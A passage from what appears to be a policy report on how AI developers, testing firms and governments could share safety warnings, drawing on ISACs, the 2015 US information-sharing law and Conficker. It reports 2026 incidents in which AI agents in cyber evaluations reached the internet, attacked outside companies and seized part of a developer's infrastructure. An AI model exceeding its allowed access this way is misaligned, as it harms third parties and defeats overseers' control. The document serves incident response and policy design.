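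No source gives the exact day Irregular told the others. If it was the evaluation partner that Anthropic notified on 27 July, it probably told them between then and 31 July, and the table uses those dates. It may have known a little earlier, since PBS reports that Irregular helped Anthropic with its review. No source establishes whether Irregular also warned clients whose models had not attacked anyone. Those clients had reason to want a warning, because they needed to check their own test logs.

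Irregular was much slower to give the public the full picture. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports asking whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. On 7 August, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not go into further details. By its own later account, Irregular had told Google about a week earlier. In its mid-August post, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so readers would reasonably have concluded that only three developers were involved.

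Google decided that its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times. It told the authorities, and Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said it had made sure the three affected companies knew. Neither statement included a date, so Google's notification lag is unknown and could be a few days or several weeks. The lag is also unknown for Meta, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) is the only source that dates Meta's case to May.

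The staggered announcements also made the events harder to interpret. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would raise questions about what models can do, while one badly configured test environment raises questions about how suppliers are managed. Irregular was well placed to see early that the cases shared a cause. It told Martin in August that the three known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but the public learned of the fourth only in September.

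The Hugging Face attack and a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August do not belong to this group. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the UK case the institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access.

### Which delays a network could have shortened

The longest delays came before anyone knew there was anything to report, so a sharing channel would have had no findings to pass on. Models attacked real systems in April and May, and nobody at the developers or at Irregular seems to have noticed until July. Irregular says the incidents were hard to notice because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because monitoring software flags almost everything in a test meant to simulate an attack.

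Anthropic found all three of its incidents within about a day of starting to look. The logs had been there for months, but it had lacked a reason to search them. When OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July, it could also have told other developers that agents in its cyber tests had reached the internet, and advised them to check their own logs. If Anthropic had reacted to that warning as quickly as it did to the public post, it would have found its incidents around 9 July, 15 days sooner. Irregular could then have closed the gap in its tests sooner too.

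Fifteen days is an optimistic estimate, because OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand what their agents had been doing and so were unlikely to send such a message. A short technical note would also have alarmed Anthropic less than the news that a rival's models had broken into a well-known company. Still, OpenAI would have lost little by sending one, since "check whether your test agents can reach the internet" reveals no trade secrets.

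The four days between Hugging Face's post and OpenAI's discovery are the clearest case of time a network could have saved. Hugging Face's evidence eventually included the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had been able to send a list of suspicious server and account names to the security teams of all the large developers on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched for its own server in minutes. It is not known when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone there recognised it, so the network might have saved less than four days. Hugging Face, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum, would also have needed access to the network.

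By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, but the time saved would still have mattered. On 19 July agents in another round of the same tests took control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and OpenAI began stopping the tests only that evening. If OpenAI had known on 17 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it would probably have stopped the tests two days earlier.

A sharing network could not have corrected the decisions inside OpenAI. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June already had the relevant evidence, and so did the team that noticed forbidden internet access in May. Outsiders could have helped only if someone had shown them the same evidence. Rules that require staff to escalate this kind of behaviour would help more, and OpenAI says it is now writing them.

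OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to notify the Australian government. It had told Hugging Face and JFrog about their problems within a day, so it was able to move fast. It may have needed time to confirm what the agent had done or to take legal advice, but a government that runs a health portal needs a first warning before the investigation is finished. A named contact and a default deadline of a day or two would have given OpenAI fewer reasons to wait.

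Google's 49 to 53 days without a public statement probably did less harm to safety, because Irregular had fixed the fault, Anthropic had already described it publicly, and the affected companies had been told at some point. A voluntary network could not have made Google publish; that would take a legal duty.

Irregular's position is easier to change. It could see from several competing developers' information that they shared a fault, but it held back its public account while they completed their own disclosures. It now wants companies to agree in advance how they will share evidence such as model transcripts. Developers could go further and contractually require testing firms to warn all their clients of a fault in their test environments within a day, without naming the client that found it.

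## Learning from cybersecurity sharing centres

When Hugging Face found the names of unfamiliar servers and accounts in its evidence in July 2026, it had no agreed way to send them to every large AI developer. A bank that finds the same kind of evidence sends it to its sector's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). ISACs date back to May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids, telephone networks and payment systems. Private companies owned most of that infrastructure, so the directive told officials to encourage them to set up a centre that would collect security warnings, remove identifying details and pass the warnings on. It left the design to industry, which built one centre per sector instead of a single national one.

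### How an ISAC passes on a warning

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) opened in 1999 and is still the standard example of a sharing centre. It is a non-profit funded mainly by members' fees, which rise with the size of the institution and the level of service. Fee schedules from the 2010s ran from a few hundred dollars a year for a small bank to about $50,000 for the top tier. Very small institutions could receive the most urgent alerts free. Low prices for small banks also benefit large ones, because a criminal who breaks into a small bank can use it to reach others.

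The centre's core is a desk of analysts who stand between the member that noticed something and the members that need to know. Suppose that a bank's staff start receiving fake invoices that install malicious software:

1. The bank's security team records the sender's addresses, the server that the software contacts and a digital fingerprint of the file.
2. It submits these through a members-only portal, either under its own name or anonymously, and marks how far recipients may pass them on.
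3. An analyst checks the details against other reports, removes anything that would identify the bank, and adds a severity rating and advice.
4. The desk publishes the warning to members. If it is urgent, a separate notification system contacts many people at once and asks each to confirm receipt.
5. Other members block the addresses, search their own logs and report what they find, and the desk updates the warning.

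Anonymity works here because the centre can confirm that a message came from a member without naming which one, and with thousands of members, the sender is hard to guess.

An ISAC also combines separate warnings. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes the job as looking at the whole range of threats and telling members which to deal with first. IT-ISAC, the information-technology sector's centre, does this through a technical committee and special interest groups, some of them devoted to AI, and exchanges warnings with other sectors through the National Council of ISACs. The paper argues from this against the AI-ISAC that the US government plans. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its description of the work is useful whoever hosts an AI network.

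Firms are less willing to share sensitive information in a large group. A warning about fake invoices can go to thousands of firms, but a bank will discuss a weakness in the payment system only with the few others that could help to fix it. In 2016 eight of the largest US banks set up a smaller body under FS-ISAC, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, to work more closely with one another and with the government on threats to the whole financial system. They also remained members of FS-ISAC.

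### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

For their first sixteen years, ISACs had no general statute protecting the companies that used them, until Congress passed one in 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act allows companies to share information about identifying and defending against cyber threats with one another and with the federal government, but does not require anyone to take part.

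The Act protects two categories of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw, a method of defeating a security control or the server from which an intruder gives orders. A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks a threat, such as a filter rule. Before sharing either, a company has to remove personal information that has nothing to do with the threat. In return it gets several protections:

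- **Lawsuits.** Courts must dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving indicators as the Act allows.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures and help one another investigate. The Act still forbids them to fix prices, divide markets, or swap cost information, customer lists and plans for future competition.
- **Public disclosure.** Information shared under the Act is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Companies also keep their legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of advice from their lawyers, as Inside Privacy notes.
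- **Regulation.** Agencies may not use volunteered indicators to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

It is uncertain how much of this would cover AI findings. After a theft of model weights, the intruder's network addresses would clearly be indicators. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the Act is about the security of systems. A jailbreak defeats a control, but a control that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen protects the public rather than the computer system. A developer's own training mistake fits worst because it involves no attacker. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so its coverage of adversarial distillation is open to argument. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing body for security companies. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026),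 he said he could argue that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would still like Congress to add distillation attacks.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported similar doubts in November 2026. Experts told it that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

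The protections have also become unreliable because Congress, which passed the Act for ten years, has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
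| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under an annual funding law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date, but the government guidance that Bureaucracy Times cites lists both gaps in the law's coverage as periods without protection. Even if the renewal is retroactive, a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not have counted on that protection.

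A longer renewal has wide support. Section 1706 of the House's defence policy bill for 2027 would extend the Act through 2035, define AI in the statute and require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk. The House passed the bill in July 2026. The Senate's version has no such extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about past work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the abbreviation CISA with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the agency with the Act. In 2025 the final defence bill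 left the renewal out.

In early December 2026 the Act's renewal was still undecided. Negotiators were finishing the defence bill, and party leaders were considering combining it with a funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap appeared inevitable, with February and the end of March both suggested as end dates. Previous stopgaps also extended the Act, so the most likely result is another extension of a few months, though a third lapse is possible. The Act's prospects improve after 3 January, when Democrats take over both chambers, as The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reports, and Paul loses his chairmanship.

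The lapses provide a rough test of how much the law matters. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might become less willing to share without it. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's ISAC, said that the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among his members, according to Paubox. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". Both men want the Act renewed, so they had reason to report any damage they saw. But Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share.

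An AI network would be such a newcomer. Its members can agree by contract to limit how they use shared information and to keep it confidential, and the contract will stay in force if the Act lapses. But a contract among six companies cannot stop an outsider from suing them or an antitrust agency from investigating them.

### What the government's automated feed achieved

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for sharing indicators at machine speed. This system, Automated Indicator Sharing, opened in 2016. Participants sign an agreement and connect a computer to the government's server, which sends them indicators that their security equipment can use without waiting for a person. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the indicators arrive in STIX, a standard machine-readable format. Participants can also send indicators, although most have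 come from government agencies.

The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has reviewed the programme about every two years. Participation was still growing in 2019 and 2020, by more than 15 percent among federal participants and 13 percent among others (DHS OIG, 2022). But the inspectors found that warnings were "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*), as federal and private users had told them in interviews.

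The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent, according to The Record's account of the inspector general's 2024 report. The inspectors blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would contribute data. They also criticised the lack of information about the programme's costs, without which nobody could judge its value for money. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that the agency attributed part of the fall to one federal partner that had stopped sending indicators over security concerns.

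Participants shared about 1 million indicators in 2023 and more than 10 million in 2024. But one private company supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the one for federal agencies, according to HSToday's *OIG: CISA Fails to Finalize Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Sharing*. By rough arithmetic, everyone else contributed 1 to 2 million, not far from the 2023 total. Meanwhile the number of users had fallen 65 percent from its 2020 peak.

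Neither count measures whether a warning stopped an attack. Academic studies get a little closer by measuring how new and how early the shared data are. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial suppliers. For 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers claimed to follow, the indicators overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 percent on average, so a defender who relied on one supplier would have missed most of the other's indicators. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one supplier had it about a month after the other. The 14 professionals interviewed for the study worried less about coverage than about their analysts' limited time, and they preferred a smaller number of relevant warnings.

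*Helping hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) examines the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members. The group mostly collected data that other sources already had. Its automatic quality check rejected many of the web addresses that members sent in, and only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of its list of malicious addresses concerned COVID-19. Those addresses were the valuable part, because existing detection systems had flagged only about a quarter of them by the time the group listed them, compared with 58 percent of the whole list.

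These studies cover commercial feeds and an open volunteer group. ISACs keep their messages confidential, so most of the public evidence for their value is testimony from people who run or use them. Members keep paying for them, which is some evidence of value but doesn't show how many attacks a centre has prevented.

### Conficker: rivals who organised themselves

Competitors have sometimes cooperated well without a sharing centre or a law. In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but millions of computers lacked it. Every day each infected machine generated a new list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses to control all the machines.

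Researchers worked out the calculation, so they too could produce each day's list in advance. If they registered or blocked every address first, the author could not use any. No company could do this alone, because security firms understood the worm but the registries that manage domains such as .com controlled the addresses. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, that included competing security firms such as Symantec and F-Secure, several registries, university researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system.

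The author responded within weeks with a new version of the worm that would, from 1 April, generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national domains. Before that date, the group had to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, many of which had never dealt with it, and it largely succeeded. A week after 1 April, the author still managed to spread an update by passing it directly from one infected machine to another, and some machines began to install spam software and fake antivirus programs. But nobody ever used the full network of infected machines for a large attack.

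A lessons-learned report funded by the Department of Homeland Security and published in January 2011 describes the group's main success as keeping the malware's author from taking control of the network. That judgement comes largely from interviews with members, and it is hard to know what the author would otherwise have done. The main failure was that more than five million computers were still infected, because the group could block addresses but could not clean other people's machines. Members also complained that the US government had contributed little and told them almost nothing.

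The group moved quickly because people who already knew one another could agree on a narrow job over a mailing list. That informality became a problem when the job grew to involve registries in over 100 countries and nobody had clear authority to speak for the group. An AI network would face the same problem in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the agents stored files on services run by companies that weren't in any sharing channel. The network should know in advance whom to call at the main cloud companies, code hosts and package registries, which can shut down an account or remove a file when developers can't.

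Conficker was also easier to discuss than a developer's own failure, since the worm belonged to none of the companies fighting it.

### Where sharing breaks down

Many organisations join a sharing scheme to receive information. A small bank may have nothing to contribute, and a large one may hold back because its lawyers see only risk in sharing. In 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general urged the government to get participants to contribute more to its automated feed, and also asked for more staff and training (DHS OIG, 2020). The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute regularly, which is reasonable for security companies because they see attacks all day. If an AI network copied the rule with a monthly quota, members would probably meet it with trivial findings.

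The opposite failure is sharing too much low-value data, and counting messages encourages it. An indicator such as a network address is easy to share, and attackers can replace it just as easily. An address that arrives after the attacker has stopped using it still takes up space in a defender's filter and may take up an analyst's time. *Helping hands* describes a coalition whose strict quality checks steered it towards ordinary phishing that other systems already caught. Accuracy and relevance need separate checks, and judging relevance usually takes a person who knows what the members are worried about.

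A scheme that depends on a few contributors is fragile. The inspectors treated even the tenfold rise in the government's feed as a warning, because one company accounted for most of it and could leave.

Official warnings are often slow because someone has to check whether they would reveal a secret source, rewrite them, or find a person with a security clearance at the receiving company. By then, an indicator may be useless. Mondaq reports that a review by inspectors general judged sharing under the Act "adequate" overall but found that significant barriers remained. Introducing compulsory reporting has also been slow. In 2022, Congress ordered a rule on reporting cyber incidents, but the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. The White House was still reviewing the rule in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

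### What carries over to AI

An AI network can copy much of how these centres work, including the analyst desk, the handling labels, urgent notifications that require a reply, and the rule that recipients report back what they found. One difference is that FS-ISAC has thousands of members, while the Frontier Model Forum's channel has six.

In a network of six members, everyone can see who never contributes, and a duty officer can telephone all of them in half an hour. But senders have almost no anonymity. If a message describes an error in a particular way of training models to reason, the other five members can probably guess who made it. An AI network therefore has to protect senders by strictly limiting what recipients may do with the information, as the Forum's agreement already does. A neutral desk could still help by combining similar reports from several members before sending anything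 out, as long as it doesn't wait for a second report during an attack.

The network will also inevitably depend on a few contributors when only a few companies train frontier models. It can reduce this dependence by taking findings from evaluators, cloud companies and victims, who see different things from the developers.

Each AI warning is likely to matter more than a cybersecurity one. A defender can miss thousands of network addresses out of 10 million without noticing. An AI network may carry only a few dozen serious warnings a year, and one about a jailbreak that yields help with a pathogen has to reach a named person who confirms receipt. False alarms are also more expensive, because a company can unblock a web address in seconds, but stopping a large training run wastes expensive computing time. The desk therefore needs people who can try to reproduce a finding on a model, which a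 conventional ISAC does not need. When they haven't had time to try, they should say how sure they are.

The format is the hardest part to borrow. A STIX record can hold an address or a file's fingerprint, and a firewall can act on either without information about how the attack works. No standard record exists for a finding about a model's behaviour. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a catalogue called ATLAS that gives common names to techniques for attacking AI systems, but it mostly doesn't cover agents that misbehave without an attacker. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software, and a particular behaviour may appear in one run out of thousands.

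Until a standard exists, a short form in ordinary language would do most of the work. It should ask for:

- what the model did, and what its operators had asked it to do
- which tools and network access it had
- how many runs showed the behaviour, out of how many
- a test or log search that the recipient can carry out
- what to do meanwhile, how certain the sender is, and whom to call

On 6 July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have used such a form to ask other developers to search their own package stores for files that no engineer had uploaded. Those developers could have started the same day without knowing anything about OpenAI's models.

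## Choosing a host and members among the bodies that exist for AI

Whoever sets up a network for sharing warnings has to decide who runs the office that receives them and who may use it. The Frontier Model Forum runs the only known channel through which rival developers exchange confidential findings about frontier models. The US government has been planning a second body since July 2025. In August 2026 a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a third, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body whose work could overlap with all three.

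### What the Forum's members signed

The Forum has published summaries of its March 2025 agreement, but not the text. Sharing is voluntary, and a finding has to fit one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can share likely attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators.
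- **Capabilities of concern** that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

The second category covers attacks on models, so it doesn't obviously fit a model that attacks someone else. OpenAI could probably have reported the behaviour of its agents in July 2026 under model autonomy, but a member in a hurry shouldn't have to work that out.

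Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum lists in its May 2026 issue brief.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for example with synthetic data that closes a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for specific threats in advance |
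| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and staged attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot odd behaviour, intruders or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

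Several of these permitted uses overlap. The list matters mainly because it excludes other uses, so a company that hears about a rival's new capability is not allowed to use the news to plan a product. Safe development will be the hardest use to police, because the same engineers often train a model to be both safe and useful.

Almost all of the nine uses concern the recipient's own models and systems. None clearly allows a recipient to warn a hospital or a cloud company outside the Forum. The full text may deal with this, and the sender can presumably warn outsiders itself. A new network should write an emergency exception into its contract so that recipients can send urgent warnings without first consulting a lawyer.

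Little is public about the legal and technical arrangements. The Forum's director calls the arrangement a "side agreement" that all members have joined (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also says the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying. The Forum says its infrastructure protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance, but does not explain how.

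According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, members share vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and safety classifiers, so they exchange working defences as well as warnings. Most of the material is technical, but some includes account identifiers, users' prompts, the model's answers and the times of suspected misuse. The Forum also holds contact details for designated staff at each company. Recipients must keep what they receive confidential and may use personal data only for AI safety and security.

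The notice also allows the Forum to hand over personal data in response to a valid court order or to prevent loss of life. The notice covers only personal data, but a court could presumably demand other records. A company should therefore assume that an investigator may read anything it sends to the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's claims for the first year are modest. In February 2026 it reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology, meaning requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. By May it was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". To test these self-reported results, an outsider would need to know how many warnings members sent, how long each took to arrive,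 and how often recipients changed something as a result.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to add other frontier developers first, and also to explore sharing with governments and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. These were all still aims in May 2026. The Forum told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

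In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale that could make warnings easier to compare. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain counts most. It is measured against what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak that scores two today may score zero in 2028. The scale concerns cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that helps with a pathogen would need a different one. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

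### Distillation and the three-laboratory talks

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Frontier Model Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. All three had published warnings about it in February, and the Forum's *Publications* page lists an issue brief on the subject from 23 February. Sharing helps because someone copying models this way can spread queries over many accounts and several providers, so each company sees only some of them. By comparing network addresses, payment details or repeated prompts, the companies can recognise the same customer.

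This exchange was a favourable test for the channel. Meserole argues that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real safety concern, but it also costs the companies money. They had strong reasons to share, and admitting that someone had copied them wasn't especially embarrassing. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that members would report their own failures. The law was also unclear when it began, since Meserole was still telling Congress in June that clearer guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable". The Forum has not published results.

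The same three companies then began talking directly. In July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google had been under way for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

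*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the three companies are modelling their plan on FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates American brokers. The most detailed account is 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It says that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator but stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and that officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. According to Business Today, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the body would have to be set up without relying on the US government to lead.

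The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into measurable standards, and accredit auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The group had listed possible leaders but had not formally approached some of them.

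The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not announced a launch by mid-November. Even if it opens on time, it would be a poor host for candid warnings. An engineer will hesitate to describe a fresh mistake to a body that accredits the company's auditors and writes the rules on what the company must report. Merging SAFA with the network could also lead Meta to leave. Meta signed the Forum's sharing agreement, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

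### The AI-ISAC that the government ordered

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to establish an AI-ISAC. Its purpose was to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

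In February 2026, seven months after the order, a "pre-decisional" draft memo with several options for the center was still moving between agencies. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. By mid-November, sixteen months after the order, the government had not announced a launch. It had moved faster on a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, but that serves a different purpose from sharing findings about the models.

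Andersen described the risks that the government might duplicate something companies already run, or design the centre so badly that companies build their own. Meserole and IT-ISAC would rather strengthen existing channels. Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated system, but the experts they consulted ranked sharing only sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind a public library of security tools and shared plans for responding to incidents. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a "fusion center" where government and industry would pool what they know about AI threats.

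Much of this disagreement goes away if different bodies handle different kinds of information. Existing ISACs can warn banks and hospitals about AI-written phishing or a flaw in a chatbot they use, because they already reach those organisations. They are much less able to judge a developer's report that its agents have started to coordinate, because that requires people who can run the model. The Forum's members have such people. A new AI-ISAC would be worth creating if it did something that neither the existing ISACs nor the Forum can do, such as passing declassified intelligence about foreign hackers to developers outside the Forum. If it only repeated other centres' alerts, it would add to the workload of already tired analysts.

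### Four kinds of host

A network could also belong to an independent non-profit. The nearest example is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, it would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations promptly and publish reusable tests and detection rules. No single vendor could control its findings. SAFE is still a draft and is open to outside proposals.

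The ratings in this table are judgements. "Capture" means that a host comes to serve the interests of whoever funds or dominates it.

| Host | Speed | Trust among developers | Legal protection | Breadth | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum (Frontier Model Forum) | Fast once running | High among members | Contract | Narrow | High |
| Independent non-profit (SAFE, if it opens) | Medium | Has to be earned | Contract | Wide | Medium, depends on funding |
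| Government body (AI-ISAC, as planned) | Slow so far | Low to medium | Potentially strongest | Wide within one country | Medium, from politics |
| Direct line between two developers | Fastest | Depends on the people | Weakest without a contract | Two companies | High, with no outsider present |

While it is in force, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects cyber-threat indicators under any host. Hosts differ more in how they treat other information, such as a report of a training mistake. Congress could give a government body special protection for such reports, but it has not done so. Trust is also a problem. Hersman was writing after a June 2026 government action against Anthropic's models, which left little goodwill between the two sides.

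Direct lines work best in the first hour, because one security lead can call another without waiting for an analyst to write anything down. But the warning reaches only those two people, and a commercial dispute can close the line just when it is needed. A short note to a host after each call would let the warning reach more people and help keep the calls focused on safety.

An industry forum has the opposite weakness from a government body. Its members trust it because they fund and control it, but that also makes it unlikely to embarrass them. Independent governance would reduce this problem for SAFE but not remove it. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers and also releases open models, so if SAFE depended on Nvidia's money, the rule against vendor control would have to work in practice.

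For the next year or two, the most practical arrangement is to keep sharing dangerous details under the Forum's contract, but to staff the desk that handles them with people who don't work for any member. An outside chair should be able to see every message and publish yearly counts. A separate non-profit can send out the warnings that many more organisations need, and each developer should keep a current phone number for every other. If members refuse the outside chair, the case for moving the whole channel to a non-profit becomes much stronger.

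### Who is outside the room

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Mistral and Cohere are not members. BetaKit reports that Mistral and Cohere, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the ten companies that signed the Paris call and so promised to give early warnings. Mistral and Cohere are the easiest outsiders to admit, because they have already accepted the principle and would mostly need to sign the contract.

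Some open-weight developers already belong to the Forum, since Meta and OpenAI have both released such models. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* names Nvidia and the start-up Reflection as American suppliers of open models, but neither is a Forum member. A jailbreak warning would still be useful to such a company, although it could help protect only the company's own hosted service and its next release. 李 reports that SAFA's planners don't expect to cover Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations, and that some people in the industry fear the body will become a barrier to them. A sharing network would repeat this mistake if it refused developers membership because their models are open.

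Chinese laboratories are the hardest to include. US developers have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, and they can hardly discuss suspected copying with DeepSeek in the group. Export-control law may also limit what they can send. Yet DeepSeek's R1 absorbed poisoned text from public code repositories, and an escaped agent can attack a server in any country. Full membership is unrealistic for now, but a narrower arrangement could work, in which a contact at each Chinese developer receives and sends warnings about immediate harm, such as "your system is under attack from this address". These warnings need not include model details, and a lawyer can approve the template in advance.

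Amazon, Google and Microsoft run three of the largest clouds, so the Forum has cloud expertise, though these companies are members because they develop AI. Smaller cloud companies and code hosts such as Hugging Face are not members. They need to receive urgent requests and send evidence, but have little use for a rival's jailbreak collection.

Testing firms are outside too, although Irregular saw a fault that affected four developers before any of the four knew that others had it. A testing firm that could read every member's findings would gain an advantage over its competitors, and might find it awkward to criticise its customers. Letting these firms submit anything but receive only warnings about test environments and tools would avoid most of these problems. Their contracts with developers would first have to allow this.

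### From six members to thirty

Suppose the network admits all of these groups and grows to 30 members. The figures below assume that a call takes five minutes, that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a given message, that each member has a 5% chance of noticing a given attack, and that members leak and notice independently of one another. The percentages are invented to show the pattern.

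| | 6 members | 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lines needed to connect every pair | 15 | 435 |
| Time for the sender to ring everyone else | 25 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Chance that a message sent to everyone leaks | 10% | 44% |
| Chance that at least one member notices an attack | 26% | 79% |

Companies that use the same tools will often miss the same attack, so the real improvement in the last row would be smaller. A large membership still helps the network collect warnings, but sending dangerous ones to every member raises the risk of a leak. The desk should accept reports from all 30 members and send the working details only to those who can use them. If a jailbreak goes to five recipients, the chance of a leak stays at 10% however many members the network has.

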